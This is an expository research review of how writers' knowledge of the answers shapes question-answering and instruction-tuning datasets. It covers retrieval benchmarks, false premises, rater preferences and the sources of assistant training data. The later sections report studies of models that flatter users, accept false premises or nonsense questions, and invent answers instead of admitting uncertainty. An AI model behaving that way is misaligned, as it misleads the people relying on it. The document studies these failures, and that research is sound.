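The learned retriever leads by only 2.5 points on TriviaQA, compared with 8 to 17 points on the datasets with sincere questions, and it trails by 19 on SQuAD. The SQuAD gap exaggerates the problem because this version of the retriever was trained on the other four datasets but not on SQuAD. Lack of training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained a retriever only on Natural Questions, it scored 69.9 on WebQuestions and 86.3 on CuratedTrec, above even the replication's BM25 scores. But those datasets, like Natural Questions, consist largely of search queries, so they were easier to transfer to than SQuAD.

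The results therefore suggest that seeing the evidence has a stronger effect than knowing the answer. They do not settle the matter, because SQuAD, the only one of the five datasets whose writers saw the evidence, also has so few articles. Karpukhin and colleagues offer shared wording and the narrow range of articles as conjectures to explain their SQuAD result.

### Changing the wording

Experiments from 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of wording. *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) is a search test built from patents for products such as coatings and cosmetics. A language model read passages from the patents and wrote questions about them. A different model then rewrote 1,500 of the questions to share fewer words with the passages. Each retriever's score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right passage appears nearer the top of the first ten results. With the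 rewritten questions, BM25's score fell by 77%, from 0.377 to 0.085, while those of six learned retrievers fell by 43% to 52%.

Rewriting the questions also changed how the systems ranked. On the original questions, BM25 beat all three open retrievers that had not been trained on these patents. On the rewritten questions, two of the three beat BM25. The passages were the same in both cases, so a narrow range of articles cannot explain the change. However, Venugopal and colleagues had not independently checked that the rewritten questions kept their meaning, so some of the drop may come from lost information.

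*Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (Kolluru and Sportsman, 2026) repeats the 2019 comparison more closely. Kolluru and Sportsman were building a search tool to help AI agents find the right instruction file, or "skill", in a large library. They first wrote 37 queries while reading the skills' descriptions. BM25 put the right skill in the top five for 94.6% of these queries, and so did a hybrid that combined BM25 with a learned retriever. Another team had written 117 queries that deliberately avoided repeating the descriptions. On those, BM25 scored 50.4% and the hybrid 73.5%.

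If Kolluru and Sportsman had used only their own queries, they would have concluded that the learned retriever added nothing. But both sets are small, and the queries may have differed in difficulty as well as wording. The other team also chose its words deliberately, so its queries are not a sample of what real users would type. Still, its work suggests that people who know the answer can write less revealing queries when an automatic test rejects any that copy the description, as it did here.

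Unlike the two experiments above, *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) varied what the writer could see, using language models as the writers. Each model received a short story about someone who needed information, then wrote the search query that person might type. In one story, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model produced a query that contrasted "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", the medical name for the human disease.

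The researchers counted terms that were prominent in relevant documents but absent from both the story and the queries people had written for it. These made up 6.84% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries when the models were given only the story, 8.02% when they were also given excerpts from relevant documents, and 10.16% when they were given a list of key terms from those documents. Most of the effect was therefore present without the evidence, presumably because the models had learned the subject in training, so a language model may be partly answer-aware even when it isn't shown the answer.

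The share of such terms explained less than 2% of the variation in retrieval scores, although removing them from queries hurt retrieval more than removing other words at random. The count of these terms is also imprecise, since human judges thought that only 45.5% of a sample would have required research. Generated queries differ from real ones in other ways too. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that real search queries were shorter, and that their most common word was "what", compared with "the" in generated queries.

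How well word matching does also depends on factors such as the size of the collection and the quality of the learned retriever it is compared with. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested retrievers on 500 generated questions about a fictional company's documents. On the full collection of about 512,000 documents, BM25 scored 50.5 and a learned retriever scored 29.9. Some of the questions came from the documents themselves, so shared wording may explain part of this 20.6-point lead. But with the same questions, the lead was 16.6 points on the smallest collection tested, which had 1,144 documents. The learned retriever used a small, general-purpose model from the Qwen3-Embedding family. In *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a Qwen3-Embedding model beat BM25 by 0.892 to 0.656 on a set of searches about COVID-19. A good score for BM25 is therefore a reason to check how the questions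 were produced, but it doesn't prove that the writers saw the evidence.

A low BM25 score does not prove that questions are sincere. According to *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), BM25 ranks a correct passage first for only 22.7% of the questions in QASPER, whose writers had read just the title and abstract of each paper. But BM25 also did poorly on a set of generated questions, after the researchers had paraphrased them and filtered out those that copied too much text.

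### Questions about images and databases

The same problem appears outside text search. VQA, a dataset of more than 750,000 questions about images, was intended partly to help people with impaired vision, but its question writers could see the images. In instructions that de Vries and colleagues reproduce, the writers were told about a "smart robot" that understood images and were asked to "stump" it with a question that any human could easily answer.

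The VizWiz project collected questions from blind people who had taken photographs with their phones and wanted to know something about them. As de Vries and colleagues recount, these questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete. They almost always began with "what", whereas a sighted writer can ask "how many" or "is it", which narrows the possible answers. About 21% required reading text in the photograph. VQA models performed poorly on VizWiz, especially on these questions.

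The VQA writers' access to the image probably explains some of the difference between VQA and VizWiz questions, since a person who can see a tin of soup has no reason to ask what the label says. It can't explain all of it, because the VizWiz photographs were often blurred or missed the object, which made many questions unanswerable, and VQA's writers were trying to stump a machine. A sighted person with a sincere question about a clear photograph would differ from both groups.

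Spider shows how evidence can shape questions about databases. Eleven computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases and were told to cover a range of patterns in SQL, the language of database queries. One question asks for the names of customers "who bought product 'food' at least once". This is close to a word-for-word reading of a query that selects customers' names where the product is "food", and a shop manager would be unlikely to phrase it that way. De Vries and colleagues found that some Spider questions mention database column names, which questions in other database datasets rarely do.

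Spider's wording also spread to a later dataset, CoSQL. CoSQL aimed to collect conversations in which people explore a database, and it gave participants Spider queries as prompts. When one prompt asked for the earliest date of any insurance claim, the participant asked what days the claims were made, and then when the earliest one was made. The prompt had already supplied most of the question, even though the participant didn't have the answer.

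### Biases in sincere questions

Datasets with sincere questions have their own distortions, because a question may drop out if the tools used to find answers afterwards can't find one. Karpukhin and colleagues' training data show how this can happen. For TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTrec, they used BM25 to find a passage containing each answer, and discarded the question if none of the first 100 results contained it. This left 2,474 of WebQuestions' 3,417 training questions. The discarded questions were those that word matching handled worst, and a learned retriever might have gained most from them.

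If a test set's annotators relied on similar tools, its questions would also favour BM25, and the learned retriever's lead on sincere questions could be an underestimate. Other tools could have the opposite effect. WebQuestions also excludes questions that Freebase could not answer, such as requests for advice.

Lee and colleagues urge researchers to stop training and testing systems on SQuAD when those systems have to search for their own evidence, although they do not present the biases in these datasets as "actionable criticisms". Their reason is that SQuAD draws on just 536 articles, not that the question writers could see the answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues designed SQuAD to test reading, so the system receives the paragraph along with the question. In such a test, it matters much less that a question reveals which paragraph it came from.

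## Questions with false premises or no answer

The writer's knowledge still affects the questions when a dataset supplies the right paragraph, as SQuAD does. SQuAD's writers highlighted an answer for each question, so a system never had to consider whether a question was answerable. The writers also based their questions on the paragraph they had just read, so the assumptions in those questions were usually true. People who don't know a subject have to guess, so some of their questions assume things that are false.

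A wrong guess often enters a question as a false presupposition, something untrue that the asker takes for granted. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) explain in *CREPE* that speakers treat a presupposition as background that everybody already accepts. The asker therefore has no reason to say they are unsure about it.

### One question, three responses

In an example from CREPE, a Reddit user observes that a 1 TB hard disk offers only about 930 GB and asks what happens to the other 70 GB. The question presupposes that 70 GB are unusable. But disk makers count a gigabyte as 1000³ bytes, while many computers count it as 1024³, so a full terabyte shows up as

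1000⁴ / 1024³ ≈ 931 GB

An assistant could respond in three ways:

- **Answer as asked.** It could say that formatting and system files take up the 70 GB. This sounds plausible, but it explains a loss that never happened.
- **Correct the premise.** It could say that nothing is missing and explain the two ways of counting.
- **Ask.** It could find out whether the computer came with a recovery partition, which would use some of the disk.

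Correcting the premise is best here because 930 matches the calculation almost exactly. If the user had written only that "some space" was missing, asking how much would make more sense.

A writer who started from the explanation would probably have asked why a 1 TB disk shows up as 930 GB. That question has no false premise, so a model trained on it would get no practice correcting one.

### How often people ask them

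The share of questions with no answer depends heavily on where annotators look for one. Asai and Choi (2020) report in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* that 50.1% of the training questions in Natural Questions and 59.9% of those in TyDi QA are unanswerable. TyDi QA's questions come from native speakers of 11 languages who did not know the answers. In both datasets, annotators looked for each answer in a single Wikipedia article and marked the question unanswerable if no single paragraph in it was sufficient.

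With help from five native speakers, Asai and Choi examined 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA to find out why they could not be answered.

| Cause | Example from Natural Questions | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, range over five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact not in the chosen article | When a television season comes out on DVD | 25% | 50–74% |
| Needs a long explanation | How two breeds of mountain dog differ | 20% | 0–11% |
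| Needs several pieces of evidence | How many Indian states have an international border | 6% | 0–32% |
| Vague or malformed question | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38% | 2–14% |
| False premise | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" | 3% | 0–6% |
| Annotator missed the answer | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* | 8% | 1–18% |

In about half of the Natural Questions cases, the chosen article lacked the answer. When the missing answer was a simple fact, Asai and Choi usually found it on a website other than Wikipedia. Vague questions were much more common than false premises, which fits Taylor's observation that people struggle to describe what they do not know.

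The 3% figure may be low because of how Google built the dataset. Yu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions contain a false presupposition, and they suspect that aggressive filtering removed others like them.

For CREPE, Yu and colleagues used 8,466 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people request simple explanations. Annotators compared each question with its most upvoted comment and recorded whether the commenter corrected something the asker took for granted. About a quarter of the questions had a false presupposition. Many were subtle. For example, someone asked how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking a hand, and the commenter explained that the blocks are weak. Another team using the same forum found a rate of 10%, because it did not count comments that only partly rejected a presupposition.

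People may bring fewer false presuppositions to chatbots. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, classified 100 questions from WildChat and found false presuppositions in about 13%, though with a sample of that size the true share could plausibly be roughly 8% to 21%. Wang et al. expect higher rates in medicine and law, where most users know little.

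Experts make these mistakes too when they haven't seen the answer. Yu and colleagues examined 48 unanswerable questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers, and found false presuppositions in a quarter of them. One writer asked how many annotators worked on a study that used none. About 10% of QASPER's questions are unanswerable, so this amounts to 2% or 3% of the whole dataset, though Yu and colleagues consider their count a lower bound.

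### Writing unanswerable questions on purpose

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tried to repair SQuAD by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions, producing SQuAD 2.0. Crowd workers read a paragraph and wrote up to five questions it did not answer. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer to each question. For example, one paragraph names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, and a careless system would answer with the name of the Act.

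These workers were still evidence-exposed writers who knew what the paragraph left out, and they often wrote questions by altering a true statement. In a sample of 100 questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, and 9 added or removed a negation. The Reddit user with the hard disk instead had a mistaken but coherent idea of how disks work, which someone who knows the facts may find hard to invent.

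Asai and Choi's results suggest that unanswerable questions are easier to detect when they were written to be unanswerable. Given the text, a leading model correctly classified 94.1% of SQuAD 2.0 questions as answerable or unanswerable, while other models correctly classified 82.5% on Natural Questions and 79.4% on TyDi QA. However, the text was only one paragraph for SQuAD and an average of 131 paragraphs for Natural Questions, so its length could explain much of the difference. Models given only the question beat always guessing the more common label by 12 to 14 points on all three datasets, so the wording alone was about equally informative in each.

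The wording gives away much more in some other collections. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studied SelfAware, which takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. Given one question of each kind, a simple program that considered only which words they contained picked out the unanswerable one 87% of the time. On CREPE, whose questions all come from the same forum, it picked out the question with the false presupposition only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

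Wagner also trained detectors on the numbers that language models compute internally while reading a question. On the same measure, detectors trained on SelfAware scored 97% to 99% on SelfAware but only 65% to 70% on CREPE. Detectors trained on CREPE itself did little better on CREPE, at 69% to 73%. Artificial questions therefore seem useful for training a detector, but testing on them greatly overstates how well it will work on real questions.

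### What raters prefer when a user is wrong

Users express false beliefs in statements as well as questions, and a rater may have to choose between a response that agrees and one that objects. If raters favour agreement regardless of the facts, training on their choices could make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users when it should not.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for responses that agreed inappropriately with users' claims in three preference datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who bring their own requests to a public website, HH-RLHF used crowd workers who played the part of users, and Community Alignment drew its annotators from five countries. A language model gave each user claim one of seven labels, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, and scored each response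 from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). Its judgements of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

HH-RLHF had a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena. This difference is consistent with people making more mistakes in their own requests than in requests they invent for a job. But some Arena users probably make false claims on purpose to test a model, and the two datasets differ in subject matter.

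The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response. The gap is the percentage of comparisons in which they did, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
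| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters only mildly preferred agreement overall, and some of that preference was justified, since a good response agrees with a true claim. The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. But the gap there was −3.5 when users made invalid claims and seemed open to correction, so those users slightly preferred being told they were wrong.

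When most claims in a dataset are valid, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, but a reward model trained on their choices may learn simply that agreement scores well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, though they measured what raters chose, not what a model learned.

A simple calculation shows why the proportion of false claims matters. Suppose that an assistant can either accept every premise or check them all. Checking catches a share c of the false premises but wrongly challenges a share f of the sound ones. If both errors are equally bad, checking is better only when the share of false premises exceeds

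f / (c + f)

If c is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the threshold is about 11%. Training would then favour accepting every premise if 5% of the questions in the dataset had false premises, and checking premises if 13% did, as in the WildChat sample.

### Tests of models in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can catch false premises without objecting to sound ones. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on a question set called Cancer-Myth. A language model generated the questions from common cancer myths, and physicians verified them. In two of the four conditions, a program repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions to improve its scores on example questions.

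| Instructions to the model | False premise ignored or reinforced | False premise fully corrected | Sound question answered normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 69% | 29% | 100% |
| First decide whether it contains a false assumption | 6% | 92% | 5% |
| Tuned on false-premise questions only | 1% | 97% | 21% |
| Tuned on both kinds | 49% | 50% | 96% |

The two sets of instructions that corrected more than 90% of the myths also led the model to challenge most of the sound questions. The trade-off was milder when the model could search the web. With web search and the instructions tuned only on false-premise questions, it fully corrected 91% of the myths and answered 62% of the sound questions normally. Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% share from WildChat and concluded that simply asking for an answer works best overall, but their weighting treats a missed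 cancer myth as no worse than an unnecessary objection, even though the myth could harm a patient much more. The result also doesn't apply to every kind of question. On a set of real search queries, the same model ignored or reinforced only 15% of false premises.

*What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) describes BullshitBench, a set of about 155 nonsense questions. One asks how much indentation style, as opposed to variable name length, explains how often a team releases software. Claude models objected most reliably, while the GPT and Gemini models tested went along with the nonsense about half the time. More reasoning sometimes led to worse results. GPT-5.4 would question a premise in one line, then spend many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. Because the questions are deliberate nonsense, the results may not predict well how models handle sincere mistakes.

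Small models differ widely in how often they invent answers to questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model that runs on users' own devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 such questions. A comparable Llama model did so for 12.7% and a Ministral model for 7.3%. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of answerable questions, so it was not cautious in general.

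### Whether training data is the cause

Gostev hypothesises that developers rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and seldom for recognising that a task makes no sense. Models might also accept a false premise because they don't know it is false, because they learned to do so from ordinary text, or because raters reward agreement.

Missing information is probably only part of the explanation. When Wagner asked models directly whether the premises in CREPE were true, their replies distinguished true premises from false ones less well than detectors that used the models' internal numbers. The models apparently contained some relevant information that their replies did not reflect.

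Raters' preferences do not seem to be the main cause either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy scores had reached at least 92% of their level after preference training. On a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether models accept a user's questionable premises, fine-tuning raised scores from 41–53% to 75–84%. This makes instruction datasets a more likely source of the problem, but fine-tuning also made the models less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Yang and colleagues did not vary who wrote the instructions.

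In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using a program to check the answers. Every problem had a solution, so a model could never earn a reward by saying "I don't know." After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to only 8% of the unanswerable problems in one test. They then repeated the training with unanswerable versions of 10% of the problems and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The figure rose to 85%, while accuracy on five sets of answerable problems fell by 0 to 7 points.

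This is good evidence that training only on answerable questions can stop a model from admitting that it has no answer. It is weaker evidence about false beliefs. A language model made the unanswerable problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact, and the trained model only had to produce a fixed phrase, not work out what somebody had misunderstood. The training also raised refusals on SelfAware from 9% to 99%, but the wording of SelfAware's questions makes it easy to tell which ones are unanswerable. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on the maths problems.

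To find out whether the writers' knowledge is responsible, researchers could train three copies of one pretrained model on instruction datasets with the same subjects, size and style of response:

- **Answer-aware:** questions from people who had seen the answers.
- **Sincere:** questions from people who had not, with responses that correct any false premises.
- **Filtered:** the sincere questions without those that have a false premise or no answer, topped up with other sincere questions to keep the size equal.

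They would then test each copy on new questions from real users, both sound and unsound. If only the sincere dataset taught a model to correct false premises without challenging sound ones, the other two datasets probably failed because they lacked false-premise questions. If the filtered dataset worked just as well, the wording or choice of sincere questions would be the more likely cause. If all three copies failed equally, researchers should consider pretraining or missing knowledge as the cause. They could check for missing knowledge by asking each copy, in a separate question, whether the premise is true.

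## Who wrote the instructions and preferences that train assistants

Results from question-answering research apply to AI assistants only if the people who wrote the assistants' training requests also knew the answers. Some did, but for many datasets no one recorded what the writers knew.

Each training example involves up to three roles: writing the request, writing the response, and judging which response is better. One person can fill all three, and a model can fill any of them. Ecological validity depends on what the request writer knew while writing. A customer who asks how to remove a wine stain is sincerely seeking an answer, even if a contractor then looks it up and writes the response. But a contractor who writes both the question and the answer may have chosen the question because they could already answer it.

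| Source of requests | Request writer | Response writer | Judge | Did the request writer know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, contractors' requests | Contractors | Contractors or models | Contractors | Yes for requests with worked examples; otherwise not documented |
| InstructGPT, customers' requests | Customers trying out the models | Contractors or models | Contractors | Not documented; probably often no |
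| Dolly, from the software company Databricks | Employees | Employees | None | Yes for questions about a passage they had copied; otherwise not documented |
| No Robots, from the AI company Hugging Face | Human annotators | Human annotators | None | Unclear |
| OpenAssistant, a volunteer project | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | Not documented |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowd workers | Models | The same crowd workers | Sometimes; mostly not documented |
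| FLAN, a set of converted language-processing tasks | Authors of the original tasks and of the templates | Answers from the original tasks | None | The answers existed before the instructions; the original askers varied |
| Self-Instruct, a method of generating requests | A model | The same model | None | Yes for classification tasks; otherwise debatable |
| UltraFeedback, a preference dataset | Writers of earlier datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 | Depends on the earlier dataset |
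| HelpSteer2, a preference dataset | Mainly ChatGPT users | Models | Human annotators | Not documented; probably often no |

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues counted how many of InstructGPT's training requests came from contractors and how many from customers.

| Training stage | Contractors' requests | Customers' requests | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
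| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

Contractors wrote the first requests because few customers sent instructions to GPT-3, which did not reliably follow them. Some requests were for any task the contractor could think of, and others were for uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate contractor first reduced the applications to vague descriptions, and the request writers worked from those.

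The contractors clearly knew the answers when they wrote requests with worked examples. A contractor might write "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and add several tweets labeled "Positive" or "Negative". From five labeled tweets, the researchers could make five training examples, each showing four labels and asking for the fifth, so the 11,295 requests include many variations on the same instruction. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many requests contained worked examples, but the lengths suggest that they were common. The median contractor request was 324 tokens long and the median response to one was 18, compared with 67 and 39 for customers.

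These customers were using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and some were probably testing the models rather than looking for answers. One example of the kind of text that customers sent to the earlier GPT-3 contains a question about what "torsalplexity" is, a question mark as the reply, and then a question about the capital of California. Whoever wrote such a request was showing the model how to handle an invented word and presumably didn't need to know the capital.

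Contractors wrote or ranked the responses to customers' requests. They had to infer what each customer wanted and, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, may have guessed wrong. Contractors could skip a request if the task was very unclear. This probably removed some requests from people who struggled to say what they needed, although contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training requests as ambiguous.

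### Requests that people wrote for a dataset

In 2023, Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to write training examples (Tech Brew, *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). The company ran a contest to encourage them, and according to Search Engine Journal they produced 15,000 pairs of requests and responses. The dataset's documentation, which DagsHub reproduces, shows that employees copied passages from Wikipedia for some types of request. An employee who then wrote a question about the passage was an evidence-exposed writer, like a SQuAD annotator.

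Halfway through collecting its dataset, Databricks let employees answer their colleagues' questions, so an employee could ask something without knowing the answer. But Databricks told those who answered to rephrase the question and to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. Someone who knew the answer could therefore reword a sincere question, and a question that no employee felt able to answer would get no response.

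The OpenAssistant project separated the roles of writing requests, replying as the assistant and ranking replies from the start, and more than 13,500 volunteers took part (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The organisers wanted questions that "reflect real-life situations and needs", including ones that people might put to a search engine or a specialist. A volunteer could easily contribute a question they sincerely wanted answered.

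However, few volunteers were probably relying on the project for an answer. They wrote so many opening requests that the project used a lottery to choose which ones other volunteers would continue. In the released data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations (78%) contained only an opening request. In the rest, the user's next message could come from a different volunteer, who might not have shared the original need.

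The organisers also told request writers not to submit "prompts without a clear request" and not to leave in typos. Yet they told volunteers who played the assistant to ask for clarification whenever a request was unclear. If the request writers followed their instructions, these volunteers would have had little reason to ask.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Crowd workers asked a model for help or advice, saw two responses, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The same person wrote the request and judged the responses, but never wrote a response. The researchers let workers choose their topics and did not record whether workers already knew the answers.

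Some of the researchers' suggestions would have led workers to write requests whose answers they already knew. The researchers proposed testing the model's honesty with nonsense questions such as "Why is it important to include machine screws when cooking pasta?" They also suggested pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking about it, which an ordinary user might do without reading the article. The pool of writers was also narrow, with about 20 workers having produced around 80% of the data at an early stage. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, which may have favoured people who enjoyed inventing requests over people with ordinary problems.

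The researchers did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links. A worker who already knew the answer could have spotted factual errors more easily, so sincere requests have a drawback when the same person also judges the responses.

### Converted and generated requests

Some instruction datasets contain older data in a new format. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes FLAN and a similar collection as conversions of more than 60 language-processing tasks. For example, a researcher can take film reviews that someone has already labelled and add the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" before each one.

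Converting an existing dataset into instructions does not change what the original writers knew. SQuAD's question writers had seen the passage containing the answer, while Natural Questions queries came from people who wanted to know the answer. Classifying a converted dataset therefore requires tracing each part to its source.

Models can also write the requests. *Self-Instruct* (2022) prompts a language model with a small set of human-written instructions to produce new ones. The model then identifies which of the new instructions are classification tasks. For these, it generates the possible labels first and then writes an input to fit each one, so the answer always comes before the rest of the request. For an instruction to detect spam, it would start with "spam" and then write a suitable email.

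For other tasks, the model writes the full request before the response. It is debatable whether the model already has the answer at that point, since it has not written one yet but will soon do so without looking anything up. The 2026 experiment on search queries suggested that such a model can be partly answer-aware. The model also has no need of its own that the response could meet.

Alpaca built on this method with different prompts and a more advanced model. Evol-Instruct then had a model rewrite Alpaca's instructions several times to make them more complex, each time adding requirements that no user had asked for.

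Preference datasets often reuse these requests. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) lists FLAN, Evol-Instruct and the benchmark TruthfulQA among the sources of UltraFeedback's more than 60,000 requests. Seventeen models wrote the responses and GPT-4 scored them. The responses and scores were new, but the requests were written with the same knowledge of the answers as those in the source datasets.

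HelpSteer2 is much smaller, with 10,681 requests, but it draws mainly on ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. Many of them presumably knew no more about the answers than any other user. They also chose which conversations to share, so the collection may favour impressive or amusing ones. WildChat avoids this bias because it records conversations without relying on users to select them.

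### Instruction backtranslation

Instruction backtranslation reverses the normal order of a conversation. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take a sentence that a person wrote in the target language and have a model generate a source sentence to match. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) applies the same idea to instructions, with web text as the response. In the account by Nguyen and colleagues, the method works as follows:

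1. Collect a few thousand ordinary pairs of requests and responses.
2. Train a model on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns p(x | y), the probability of a request x given a response y.
3. Take a piece of text y from the web and treat it as a finished response.
4. Have the reversed model generate an instruction x that would call for this text.
5. Train another model in the normal direction, have it score each new pair from 1 to 5, and keep only the pairs that score 5.
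6. Train the assistant to produce y when it receives x.

The original project produced 41,800 pairs this way. The method is attractive because the web contains a huge amount of useful writing, while paying people to write good responses is expensive.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *REInstruct*, give an example of an instruction that a model generated from an article on travelling safely. The article offers tips for readers' "final trips of the summer", such as dressing modestly and packing light. The model wrote "Give me some safety tips for my final trips of the summer", repeating the article's phrase. Few travellers would mention that it was their last trip of the summer, since this has no bearing on the advice.

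The reversed model is the purest case of an answer-aware writer because it receives only the answer, and the filter then removes instructions that don't fit that answer well. By contrast, a SQuAD annotator could be curious about something the paragraph left out, and a doctor writing a test case can remember real patients.

Starting from the answer would do no harm if two conditions held. The web texts would have to resemble the responses that users need, and the reversed model would have to generate the requests that people with those needs would actually write. The share of training examples that contain a request x is

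share of x = Σ q(y) × p(x | y)

where q(y) is the share of the selected texts that y makes up, and the sum runs over all the texts. Suppose that the best response to 20% of users' requests is a clarifying question, but only 1% of the selected texts are clarifying questions. Even a perfect reversed model would then produce vague requests of this kind for only about 1% of the dataset.

Neither condition holds well in practice. Chen and colleagues kept texts in which several paragraphs began with verbs such as "dress" or "travel", and removed short texts and those with too many first-person pronouns. This favours how-to guides and leaves out most text that resembles half of a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues trained their reversed model on 3,200 OpenAssistant examples, and Chen and colleagues used about 3,000. Both models therefore learned what a request looks like from volunteers who were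 avoiding typos and unclear requests.

Web pages also make awkward responses, so both teams added a rewriting step. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat improve each text in light of the generated instruction. Chen and colleagues trained their own rewriting model on examples from ChatGPT, which sometimes apologised that the text did not contain enough information to answer the instruction. They kept these refusals when training the rewriting model, but used simple rules to filter similar replies out of the final data, which also removed some of the instructions without an answer.

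### Comparing instructions with the same response model

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the source of the instructions matters when the same model writes all the responses. They took 12,800 instructions from each of several datasets and replaced the original responses with new ones written by Llama-2-70B-chat. They then trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, on each set. They compared the trained models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 questions on which GPT-4 judges whether a model's response is better than one from an older OpenAI model.

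Instructions from ShareGPT users produced the best model. Filtered backtranslated instructions came next, ahead of those from Alpaca and Self-Instruct. Open Orca, whose instructions come from FLAN, also did poorly, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its tasks may have been too limited and repetitive.

ShareGPT's instructions were much longer than the backtranslated ones, so the researchers repeated the test without ShareGPT instructions of more than 514 tokens. This brought the ShareGPT average down to about 69 tokens, the same as for the backtranslated instructions. The shorter instructions did worse than the original selection but still beat the backtranslated ones, so length explains only part of ShareGPT's advantage.

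This is good evidence that requests from chat users contain something useful that generated instructions lack, but it doesn't show that the difference comes from users not knowing the answer. ShareGPT's instructions were written by people and the backtranslated ones by a model, and the two sets also covered different subjects. An automatic tagger found an average of 6.2 distinct topics and intentions per ShareGPT instruction, compared with 3.1 for Self-Instruct. The benchmark could also miss some benefits of realistic requests, because GPT-4 was the judge and nobody with a real need used the models.

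Better responses can outweigh worse instructions. When Nguyen and colleagues used each dataset's own responses, their backtranslated and rewritten data scored 74.4% to ShareGPT's 72.7% with the small model and 91.7% to 88.6% with a larger one. A developer who cares mainly about these scores would have reason to choose the backtranslated data, even though its instructions were less useful on their own.

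### More recent datasets

Some newer forms of backtranslation put even more of the answer into the request. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated about 237,000 training examples in the humanities and social sciences from web documents. Each instruction has to specify the document's subject, genre and length, summarise its key points, and describe its structure and narrative voice. The model also invents a persona for each instruction, with its own outlook and tone.

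A persona can make the wording of instructions more varied, but the model still has access to the document when it writes them. Someone who wants an essay on loneliness in cities might know the subject and the length, but could rarely list the essay's main points in advance. Someone who could list them would need more help with the prose than with the ideas.

Peng and colleagues also check whether each instruction is complete enough. They have a model answer the instruction without seeing the document, then compare its answer with the original. They keep the instruction only if the answer covers the same main content. A short, vague request would usually fail, since many different essays could satisfy it.

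The check raised the trained model's average score across eight abilities from 51.3 to 55.2. Showing the document to the model that wrote the final responses then raised it to 57.8, compared with 51.7 for a model trained on WildChat. This comparison does not show that real requests are worse for training, because ChatGPT wrote the WildChat responses and a different model wrote the new ones. The last step shows that changing the responses alone can make a considerable difference. But the results give developers an incentive to select requests that describe their own answers.

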